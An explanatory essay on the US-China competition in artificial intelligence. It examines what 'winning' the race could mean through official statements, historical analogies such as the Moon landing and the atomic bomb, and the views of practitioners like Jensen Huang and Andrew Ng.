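# Can the US-China Rivalry in Artificial Intelligence Be Won?

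## What is the "AI race" between the United States and China?

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies build most of the AI in both countries. The governments fund research, restrict what the other side can buy, and talk to each other about the dangers. Many American politicians describe this competition as a race that one side will win and the other will lose. This race framing implies a finish line, an identifiable event that ends the contest and gives the winner a lasting prize. The two governments have never agreed on such an event, and people who work on AI disagree about whether one could exist.

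### The technology and its vocabulary

The competition centres on large general models such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals. One such model can write prose and software, translate, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little help. Developers train the model to do these things rather than programming each skill separately. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or "weights", until it is good at predicting vast amounts of text and other data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. A frontier model of 2023 is ordinary today, so reaching the frontier cannot by itself end the race.

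Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. A developer trains a frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips, which work together for weeks or months, and then needs more chips to answer users' requests. These chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the best known of them and relies on factories in Taiwan to make them. Because few firms can do either job, governments can limit access to chips through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods or know-how abroad without a licence. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found researchers treating chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the scarce ingredient through which states try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb-maker must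 physically have the uranium, whereas a Chinese company can rent chips that stay in a data centre in a third country.

Models are even harder to confine. A developer can keep a model's weights secret and sell access over the internet, as the leading American laboratories do with their strongest systems. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published, so a country that cannot buy the best chips may still be able to use a model that someone else trained on them.

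Two further terms describe systems that people expect or fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Hatz uses the terms in roughly this way. But Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, a column from autumn 2025, defined AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power, which is close to what others would call superintelligence. Two officials who talk about reaching AGI first may therefore mean different things.

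In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has a second, much wider meaning. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order defines SI using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. An ordinary spam filter would probably qualify. An American official who speaks of leading in SI is therefore not necessarily talking about machines that outthink people. Usage varies even inside the government, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

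### Three things "race" can mean

In a sporting race, the runners agree beforehand on the course and the finish line. The race ends when someone crosses first, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The closest equivalent in great-power politics is the Moon race. President Kennedy named the goal in 1961, and when Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, it was clear that the United States had reached it. Hatz notes that the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart has used the American-Soviet space race to think about AI because of the role prestige played in it. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but kept its rockets, its nuclear weapons and its standing as a superpower for two more decades, so winning a race with a clear finish line need not bring a lasting advantage.

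An arms race has no finish line. Two rivals build up their forces because each fears the other, and every addition gives the opponent a reason to add more. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which one state takes measures it regards as defensive and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. One side can be ahead for years. The build-up stops when the rivals reach an agreement, one of them runs out of money or collapses, or they fight.

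An innovation race lies somewhere between the two. Several inventors pursue the same discovery, and the first takes a patent or captures the market, so the runner-up may have spent a fortune for nothing. There is a winner, as in sport, but the competitors do not know how far away the discovery is or how close their rivals are. Much of the talk about reaching AGI first describes this kind of race. But a patent is valuable because courts stop other people from using the invention, and no court could stop a Chinese laboratory from building AGI just because an American one had already built it. The first builder's advantage would have to come from something else.

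These meanings of "race" can also be combined. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that has both the security dilemma of an arms race and the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner. The model is a simplified mathematical game, and its results apply to the United States and China only to the extent that a first-mover advantage really exists.

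### Is it an arms race?

Politicians began calling the AI race an "arms race" early on. In a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, the candidate Andrew Yang warned that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that the phrase was wrong and counterproductive. They argued that machine learning is a large toolbox of statistical methods that can recognise objects in a photograph or compose a symphony, and that it is hard to say what it would mean for a whole nation to be "better" at it.

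Hatz reports broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that improves for decades. Electricity is another example. An army would lose a war without it, yet nobody describes the electrification of the world as an arms race. AI also differs from the missiles of the Cold War, which states ordered and owned, and which their rivals could try to count. Private companies do much of the research in AI, and because the product is digital, outsiders have trouble detecting what a rival possesses. Hatz cites only a couple of works for this agreement, so it would be rash to call it unanimous. But her review covers scholars who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and one might have expected them to be the most comfortable with the term "arms race".

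The same scholars object to calling the whole competition an arms race, but they accept that it could contain one in military AI, such as autonomous drones, targeting software and cyberweapons. Military AI fits the classic pattern of two armed forces watching and responding to each other. In 2019, Pascal and Hwang expected that, for the foreseeable future, AI would bring only incremental improvements to existing weapons and to commanders' view of the battlefield. That forecast looks less secure in 2026, now that the American and Chinese presidents have discussed how far machines may take part in military decisions. But their point about the toolbox does not depend on the forecast, because most uses of AI would remain civilian even if the military ones became decisive.

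For the same reason, Pascal and Hwang worried that describing every AI product as a weapon would make it much harder to share data and software and to work together on problems such as pandemics. People who believe that military and civilian AI are inseparable, because the same model can debug a bank's software or break into it, will think that loss is justified.

### A short history

The competition has no agreed starting date. These are the events that people on all sides of the argument refer to most.

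- In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, delivered its final report. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the coming AI era.
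- On October 7, 2022 the US Commerce Department announced controls on China's ability to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips, which it linked to military uses in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- On January 20, 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's comparable model on several tests. A week later investors sold American chip shares heavily.
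- On July 23, 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, with "winning the race" in the title. Trump spoke the same day at a summit in Washington under nearly the same slogan.
- From May 13 to 15, 2026, by the dates that Fudan University (2026) gives, Trump paid a state visit to Beijing. He and President Xi Jinping discussed AI there, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
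- On September 24, 2026 Trump received Xi at the White House. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, as described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- On November 19, 2026 the two presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific summit, an encounter that Ng (2026) covered in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

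The United States has continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips while holding talks with it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the rental of advanced chips through new rules on remote access, which ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Direct sales also remained limited. Bessent said the best chip Chinese customers could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes as the company's second tier. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

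### The dispute

The Trump administration says it aims to win the race. Its officials also defend the more modest goal of keeping a lead, often at the same time. Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must maintain their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using in cyberattacks. He may well be right, but the laboratories must renew such a lead every few months, and nothing in his argument implies that this work would ever be finished.

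People who expect superintelligence have a stronger case that someone could win outright. They point out that AI may come to speed up the research that produces better AI, and a small lead could then grow until no rival could close it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz summarises, take this prospect seriously enough to suggest a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, in which each power would threaten to attack the other's AI infrastructure so that neither dared to bid for dominance alone.

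Many of the engineers and executives who build AI say they see no finish line, only a technology that keeps improving while competitors keep catching up. Some foreign-policy analysts have reached a similar view for different reasons. Pascal and Hwang considered American leadership in AI imperative but distinguished it from winning, since a leader also has to shape rules, spread the benefits and keep the rivalry from ending in war. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubted that anyone would recognise the moment when improving models became AGI. He also suspected that China might be running a different race.

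How much a government should risk to stay ahead depends on whether it thinks the race has a finish line. If there is one and the prize is permanent, a few months' lead could justify almost any sacrifice, including hurried safety testing, a costly break in trade and the refusal of agreements that would slow both sides. If there isn't, the same lead is a temporary advantage and not worth such sacrifices. But a country that paced itself for an endless contest could lose to a rival that reached a finish line first. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Froman asked what could happen in so short a time to put the first country to reach AGI in a categorically different position from the second, a question that anyone who believes the race can be won needs to answer.

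## What would count as winning?

When asked whether the AI industry should slow down, President Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, on September 13, 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In November he repeated that whoever wins this race wins everything (El Watan, *ترامب*, 2026). Neither remark specifies what the prize is or when someone would win it. Other American officials have been more specific, but they have not all named the same prize.

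### What officials say the prize is

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the fullest official account of what winning would mean. It opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed the introduction (Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio) expect the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", roughly the chips, models and applications that other people build on, to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Their introduction mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Later pages add that America must have the most powerful AI systems, lead in applying them, and speed up their adoption in slow sectors such as health care.

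In a quotation printed at the front of the plan, Trump calls on the country "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That is an odd way to describe a race, because a race ends and dominance has to be maintained. China could also end "unchallenged" dominance at any time by challenging it. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* quotes Rubio, the secretary of state, as saying the plans would help ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". If the world already runs on American technology, then by this measure the United States was already winning when the White House published its plan, and the task is to keep winning.

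Sacks has come closest to defining winning with a number. In June 2025 he told an audience in Washington that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. A month later in Pittsburgh he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the market. If Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and chips, had the 80 percent instead, he said, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. A thread on X from late July, preserved by Thread Reader, attributes to Trump a similar definition without the number, in which winning means that the world runs on the American technology "stack" (the layers of chips, models and applications)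 and not on China's.

People responsible for defence tend to define winning in military terms. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warned that if China took the lead, it could strengthen its weapons, step up cyberattacks on American industry and threaten US economic security (Elgan, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". The law professors Arbel and Tokson quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), alongside Vice President JD Vance, who feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

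Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described what losing would mean, but not winning. He said in September 2026 that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In April he had put the American lead at three to six months, according to a report carried by the Miami Herald. Together, the two remarks imply that the United States will be within six months of catastrophe for as long as its lead stays that small. They are also hard to reconcile with China's experience. By Bessent's account China was behind, yet its economy, army and AI laboratories kept functioning. He could answer that being behind will do far more harm once AI systems are much more powerful. Winning would then depend on reaching a particular level of capability, which he would have to specify.

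*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, says that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning looks like. This is slightly unfair to Sacks, who did offer a number, but fair to the officials as a group, because a country could achieve what one of them wants and still fail by another's standard.

### Six possible finish lines

A goal counts as a finish line only if it passes three tests. It must be marked by an identifiable event, or nobody can tell when the competition is over. Both sides must recognise that event, because a side that doesn't think it has lost will keep competing. And what the winner gains must last, or it will soon have to compete again. The table applies these tests to the six goals that come up most often.

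| Possible finish line | Is there an identifiable event? | Would both sides recognise it? | Would the prize last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to AGI or superintelligence | Not on present definitions | Doubtful, and a laboratory might keep it secret | Disputed |
| Largest share of the world market | Only if someone picks a threshold and a date | Unlikely, since they could count differently | As long as customers stay |
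| Power to set standards | Sometimes, one standard at a time | Often | The standard may last longer than its author's advantage |
| Military superiority | Only a war or a surrender | Yes afterwards, not before | Only while the loser stays disabled |
| Widest adoption | No, adoption is gradual | No agreed measure | The benefits may last, but both sides can have them |
| Best model on a leaderboard | Yes | Yes, though they may dispute its importance | Until a better model appears |

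Many people in Silicon Valley think of winning as reaching AGI or superintelligence first. AGI is defined in so many ways that a laboratory's claim to have reached it would mostly start an argument over whether it had. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* points out that there is not even a good measure of which of two models is smarter. Whether the winner's lead would last depends largely on whether the first such system could improve itself faster than anyone else could catch up.

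Sacks does not seem to treat superintelligence as the goal. In August 2025 he argued that close competition among frontier models had proved the "doomer" forecasts wrong. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that it now looked far-fetched for one model to dominate all the others. When several AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He may have been goading them more than advising them. Still, he would be unlikely to suggest that his own side stop short of superintelligence if he believed that the first country to reach it would win everything.

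Market share looks more promising because it is a number, but the two governments could disagree about how to count it. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes a September 2025 interview in which Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said of winning that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Nobody has a complete count, and Chinese use is especially hard to measure. Even with perfect data, both countries could count the same customer as their own, such as a German company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips.

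Success in one layer of the stack can also come at the expense of another. At the same event, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China is self-defeating because it helps Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and slow its progress. If both are right, the United States would gain share in chips and lose it in models, and someone would have to decide which mattered more. Sacks's 80 percent measure is also incomplete, since he did not say who would have won if the Americans ended up with 55 percent and the Chinese with 40. Even if the Americans reached 80 percent in 2030, customers could still change suppliers in 2031.

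"Setting the standard" can mean two things. Sacks meant that most of the world should use American technology. He wanted it "to become the standard", which "you can measure" by market share, so his goal is the same as the previous one. But a standard can also be a technical rule that many manufacturers follow so that their products work together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that whoever wins will build "the AI rails for the world". The history of railways shows that such a standard can long outlast the dominance of the country that set it. Much of the world still uses the track width that British engineers settled on in the early nineteenth century, including China, for the world's largest high-speed network, but Britain no longer dominates railways. To keep the benefit, the country that sets a standard must also control something that its users cannot get elsewhere.

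Adoption has the strongest economic case as a measure of winning, but it is the least useful for deciding when the contest is over. According to the Action Plan, the bottleneck in getting the full benefit of AI is not necessarily a shortage of models or applications but how slowly large organisations take them up. If that's right, much of the gain will go to whichever country's hospitals, factories and offices learn to use AI well. But an American hospital that diagnoses patients faster takes nothing away from a Chinese one that does the same. The White House does want comparisons in national security, and asks the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to assess regularly how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI. A government can use such assessments to see whether it is behind, but not to establish that the contest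 has ended.

Topping a leaderboard is a definite result, but it does not end the race. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to take first place on Frontend Code Arena, a platform for evaluating AI. Sacks called this "concerning" and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, in a post covered by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He did not say that the race was lost, and there was no reason to, because the United States could still compete.

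### The Moon landing and the atomic bomb

Officials and commentators often compare the AI rivalry to two earlier contests that seem to have had clear winners. The White House writes in the Action Plan that America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race." The Moon landing passes the first test, as even Arbel and Tokson, who reject the comparison for AI, accept. It also passes the second, with a qualification. The Soviet government acknowledged the landing, but for about twenty years it denied that it had been trying to get there first.

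The Soviet Union had also won the earlier stages. It put the first satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit in 1957 and the first human in April 1961. President Kennedy then asked his advisers for a goal in space that the United States had a chance of reaching first, and the Moon was far enough away to give American engineers time to catch up. If the two countries had agreed in 1956 to race for the first satellite, historians would record a Soviet victory. Liu and Widder recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment". People use the phrase as a warning, but the United States launched its own satellite less than four months after Sputnik, so the episode also shows that being first can matter little.

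American astronauts last landed on the Moon in December 1972, less than three and a half years after the first landing. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first space station. Axios describes the space race as inconclusive, and notes that both countries retreated from further human exploration for decades after the Moon landings. The United States kept the prestige of having been first on the Moon, which American officials were still drawing on in 2025, but the White House promises much more than prestige from AI.

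The atomic bomb is a better comparison for anyone who expects AI to bring military power. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. Its monopoly was undisputed and lasted about four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from going further, though this is impossible to prove either way, but it did not make him give up what he had. The pattern repeated with the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952 and the Soviet Union matched in 1955.

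The bomb also shows how poorly competitors can judge their own race. The Americans started building it because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 American investigators found papers showing that the German project was far from producing a weapon, and Germany surrendered before the first American test.

Dan Wang, who wrote a bestselling book on China's engineering state, doubted that either country could win a final victory in AI. In his annual letter for 2025, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he wrote that Silicon Valley's talk of AI made more sense to him once he learned the term "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2014 for a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". A superintelligence might provide such a lead by crippling an enemy's command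 systems, or by improving itself until nobody could catch up with its owner's science. Wang was doubtful because Chinese laboratories were behind American ones, but not by years. If an American laboratory built superintelligence, Chinese laboratories would probably follow soon after, and unless the advantage was decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb. He preferred to speak of winning "the AI future", meaning building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use the technology.

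Sam Roggeveen, who runs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agreed that the race metaphor had never seemed satisfactory. But he pointed out that being first to build the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it before the United States. It's less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. He concluded that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a superweapon that eclipses even nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival like the Second World War or a long contest for advantage like the Cold War.

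Both of his conditions must hold. Four years is a very long time in a total war, when the side with the new weapon is already using everything else it has. In peacetime, the country with the monopoly has to decide whether to attack a country that has not attacked it, and the United States chose not to during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The US-China rivalry in 2026, with its summits and regular talks on AI, is much closer to peacetime. A temporary monopoly on a superweapon would therefore produce a final victory only if the country that held it were willing to start a war.

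### Victory by disabling the rival

Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Each advance gives its owner a battlefield advantage only until other countries with the means to build it do so. A country could therefore win a lasting victory only by using a temporary advantage to disable its competitor for good. It could conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, which would take widespread destruction and then constant monitoring, or threaten annihilation so credibly that the other country submitted permanently. They consider any of these a catastrophe and a moral abomination, but their main point is that few people who hear a politician promise to "win the race" take the words to mean a war of domination. They say a politician who does mean that should defend it openly.

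It might not even work. Many of China's nuclear systems, as they note, are neither connected to networks nor easy to disrupt with cyberattacks, so a country with far better AI could still lose its cities to nuclear retaliation. And a government that saw its rival about to acquire such a weapon might strike first.

The claim that only disabling the rival could end the contest is a little too strong. The Soviet Union dropped out of the Cold War without being conquered when it fell apart in 1991. This is the best precedent for the view that the United States can outlast China, but it offers limited support. No lead in a single technology caused the collapse, and no American government could have predicted its date. Russia also kept the nuclear arsenal, and a generation later it was again a military rival of the United States.

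Arbel and Tokson raise another difficulty for their own case, which is that leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips, have lasted for decades. They attribute this to factories, huge capital investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas knowledge of AI spreads through papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers. The examples show that a military lead can last without a war, but not that a lasting lead ends the contest, since China kept building up its air force the whole time American stealth aircraft were better than its own.

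### A lead that is worth having anyway

Who is ahead may still matter. Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other industry that competes worldwide. They want governments to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as they would for medicines or cars. The Harvard economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter in some areas and not in others, as Sweet reports in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026). A government that accepts his view has to work out which areas those are.

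In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough technological and military strength to deter aggression, and that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks which capabilities a country should lead on, by how much and for how long. Deterrence gives a partial answer. A country needs forces strong enough that attacking it is not worth the risk, which is a lower standard than "unchallenged" dominance and one that both sides can meet at the same time. House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat can be correct even if there is no final prize to lose.

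Even a short lead can be useful in cybersecurity. When Bessent spoke of a lead of three to six months in April 2026, he was praising Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company was releasing it only to a few carefully chosen organisations. A bank with early access can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have a model as capable, and those repairs stay useful after China has caught up. But the bank has to make them during those few months, and the next model will probably find flaws that this one missed.

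## Which AI practitioners reject the finish line, and why?

Several prominent people who build AI expect any lead to be useful but temporary. The best known is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years. He also had a larger financial stake in the question than almost anyone else, and he did not always give the same answer.

### Jensen Huang's endless race

On April 30, 2025, Huang told reporters in Washington that China was "not behind" in AI, or at most "right behind", and called the contest "a long-term, infinite race", Cove reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. On the BG2 podcast that September, he said China was "nanoseconds behind us" and ridiculed people who thought the gap was two or three years. He also described the contest as "a very long term race", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

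Then, on November 5, he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race." He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing was subsidising energy for companies that used Chinese chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Later that day he issued a milder statement, saying again that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital that America win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

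Nobody can win an infinite race, so Huang can't have meant all of this literally. A month later John Hamre, the head of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked him whether the United States was really losing. Huang replied, "It was a very good headline," and said the newspapers had left out "the disclaimer part". He also said that the best American models were about six months ahead and American chips "generations ahead", so he had been using "nanoseconds" loosely (transcript in CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

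Huang was more tentative with the podcaster Joe Rogan that same week. "We've always been in a tech race with someone," he said (cryptonewz, 2025). According to TechSpot, when Rogan asked whether winning this race could be critical for national security, Huang answered that nobody really knows how AI will affect geopolitics.

Jensen Huang rejected a finish line most plainly in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 had alarmed investors and some of Trump's advisers. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint". He said both countries would be around for a long time and "We're going to continue to use AI forever."

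Huang's estimates of the gap swung from nanoseconds to generations, but from April 2025 onwards he repeatedly claimed that the contest is very long or endless. That claim suited Nvidia's commercial interests. In May 2025 he expected the Chinese market for AI chips to reach about $50 billion within two or three years, and Nvidia had just said that blocked sales would cost it $5.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). He said Nvidia had once held 95 percent of that market. If a decisive event were a few years away, Washington would have a strong reason to keep the best chips out of China until then. That reason is weaker if the contest has no such event, and Nvidia's customers will then need new chips indefinitely. When he defended Chinese open-weight models, Huang told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips."

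When Huang predicted a Chinese victory, Nolan (2025) suggested that he might have a vested interest. Huang had already answered that charge on the BG2 podcast, where he said that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". He is right that an interest doesn't disprove his view, but it is a reason not to rely on his word alone.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) connected the resignation with media reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese government agent, which the AP could not independently confirm. Even if true, the reports would bear on Huang's motives, not on whether AI has a finish line.

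It helps to consider critics who don't sell chips, such as Dean Ball. He is a policy analyst, not a practitioner, but he knows the official case for racing from working on the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. In Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*, he grants that the two countries are racing "in a sense" but calls the race an "especially inapt metaphor" because it implies clear boundaries and a defined finish line.

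### Too many things to be ahead in

The clearest technical statement of the view comes from Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, later led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, and now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI. In his July 2025 letter *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, he argued that AI is not one technology and that countries lead in different parts of it. For example, he wrote, the United States had long led in large-scale cloud AI and China in surveillance. He thought that talk of a "race to AGI" wrongly treats AGI as a discrete invention. He wrote that progress will be continuous and that "there is no single finish line". If a company or country declares that it has reached AGI, he expects this to be mainly "a marketing milestone".

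Suppose someone scores two countries on several abilities. If one country scores higher on all of them, it is ahead. If each scores higher on some, which country is ahead overall depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

At CSIS, Huang divided AI into five layers and compared the two countries on each. He said China had twice as much energy as the United States and could build much faster than the Americans, who needed about three years to put up a data centre. The United States was generations ahead in chips. It also led in frontier models, but China was "way ahead" in open source. He feared that the United States could fall behind in applications because Americans were more suspicious of AI than the Chinese. These were offhand judgments, and some served his argument for selling chips. But anyone who accepts them can name either country the leader, depending on which layers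 they weight most heavily.

The argument is weaker for frontier models than for the industry as a whole. A general model's abilities tend to improve together, since the same system writes software, solves mathematical problems and finds security flaws. The weight given to each ability isn't arbitrary either. An army may care about one ability far more than the rest, and people who expect superintelligence care most about the ability to do AI research, because a system with it could help improve all the others. Ng's examples of cloud computing and surveillance don't address that possibility.

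He still thinks leadership matters, because an advantage in AI brings "a proportionate advantage" in economic growth and national power. He contrasts this with a 100-metre sprint, where a tiny difference in speed decides who gets the gold medal, and says the outcome in AI will not be "winning or losing everything". In the same letter, he warned that China now had a path to surpass the United States, and he wanted democracies to clear away obstacles to AI development.

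This argument depends on the word "proportionate", and Ng himself gives a reason to doubt it. He writes that a high growth rate, compounded for a few years, "quickly becomes an unstoppable force". If two countries' AI industries start out the same size, and one grows by 60 percent a year while the other grows by 50, the first will be 38 percent larger after five years and 91 percent larger after ten. This example still has no finish line, because nothing special happens in any particular year and the slower country can catch up if its growth picks up. But a country that doesn't worry about the gap until a dramatic event occurs may be too late.

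Ng teaches people to build applications and invests in start-ups that do so. Both businesses benefit from cheap open models and light regulation, and in the letter he favours open technology and fewer roadblocks. Neither business obviously depends on whether AGI is a discrete invention, so his commercial interests bear more on his policy advice than on his technical claim.

### Milestones that give way to harder ones

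A second argument starts from how people measure AI. They set a test that current models fail, later models pass it, and someone sets a harder test.

The FrontierMath benchmark went through the whole cycle. The research group Epoch AI built it from original mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, were at the level of mathematical research. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no other model had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models from one another.

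In July 2025 someone could reasonably have proposed Tier 4 as a finish line. It was hard, it had a maximum score, and both countries could have recognised the result. An American company reached the maximum score first, in fourteen months. But it's difficult to name anything that Chinese laboratories could do before September 2026 and could not do afterwards. The competition went on, and laboratories turned to problems that no mathematician had solved. Mathematics has no last problem, and Tier 4 had a maximum score because Epoch AI had to stop adding problems at some point.

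Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who formerly ran the headset maker HTC's business in China, makes the general point in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that a race to be first on a benchmark has "a clear finish line and a single winner", but argues that the lead changes hands monthly and brings no durable advantage. He thinks the competition to get developers and customers to adopt a platform, which he calls "an infinite game", matters much more. He has worked for years in both countries' technology industries, so he has more to lose than most people from a complete break between them. The FrontierMath result supports his main point and is easier to check than his claim that the lead changes monthly.

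In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM then retired the machine, but other programmers went on building stronger chess programs, which still compete with each other decades after the best human players stopped being serious opposition. So overtaking people need not end the contest between machines or keep the first winner ahead.

This evidence shows that past milestones were not finish lines, but it can't rule out a future one of a different kind. A chess program that beats Kasparov doesn't design the next chess program, but an AI system that can do AI research might help design its successor. Someone who expects this could cite FrontierMath as evidence that such an ability may be close, since the best score rose from 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months.

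### The cost of staying in front

An AI laboratory that wants to remain first has to keep retraining or replacing its models, whereas Apollo 11 permanently made the United States the first country to land people on the Moon. A model's built-in knowledge stops where its training data stop. Users find its faults, attackers find ways around its safeguards, and competitors release something cheaper or better.

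The hardware ages as well. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that most current models had been trained on Hopper, an Nvidia chip design from 2022. Nvidia had since brought out a successor, Blackwell, and was preparing another, Vera Rubin. Huang said American data centres are short of electricity, so Nvidia has to keep redesigning its chips to get more work out of every watt. A country that stopped buying new chips would keep its old models but would soon lose its lead.

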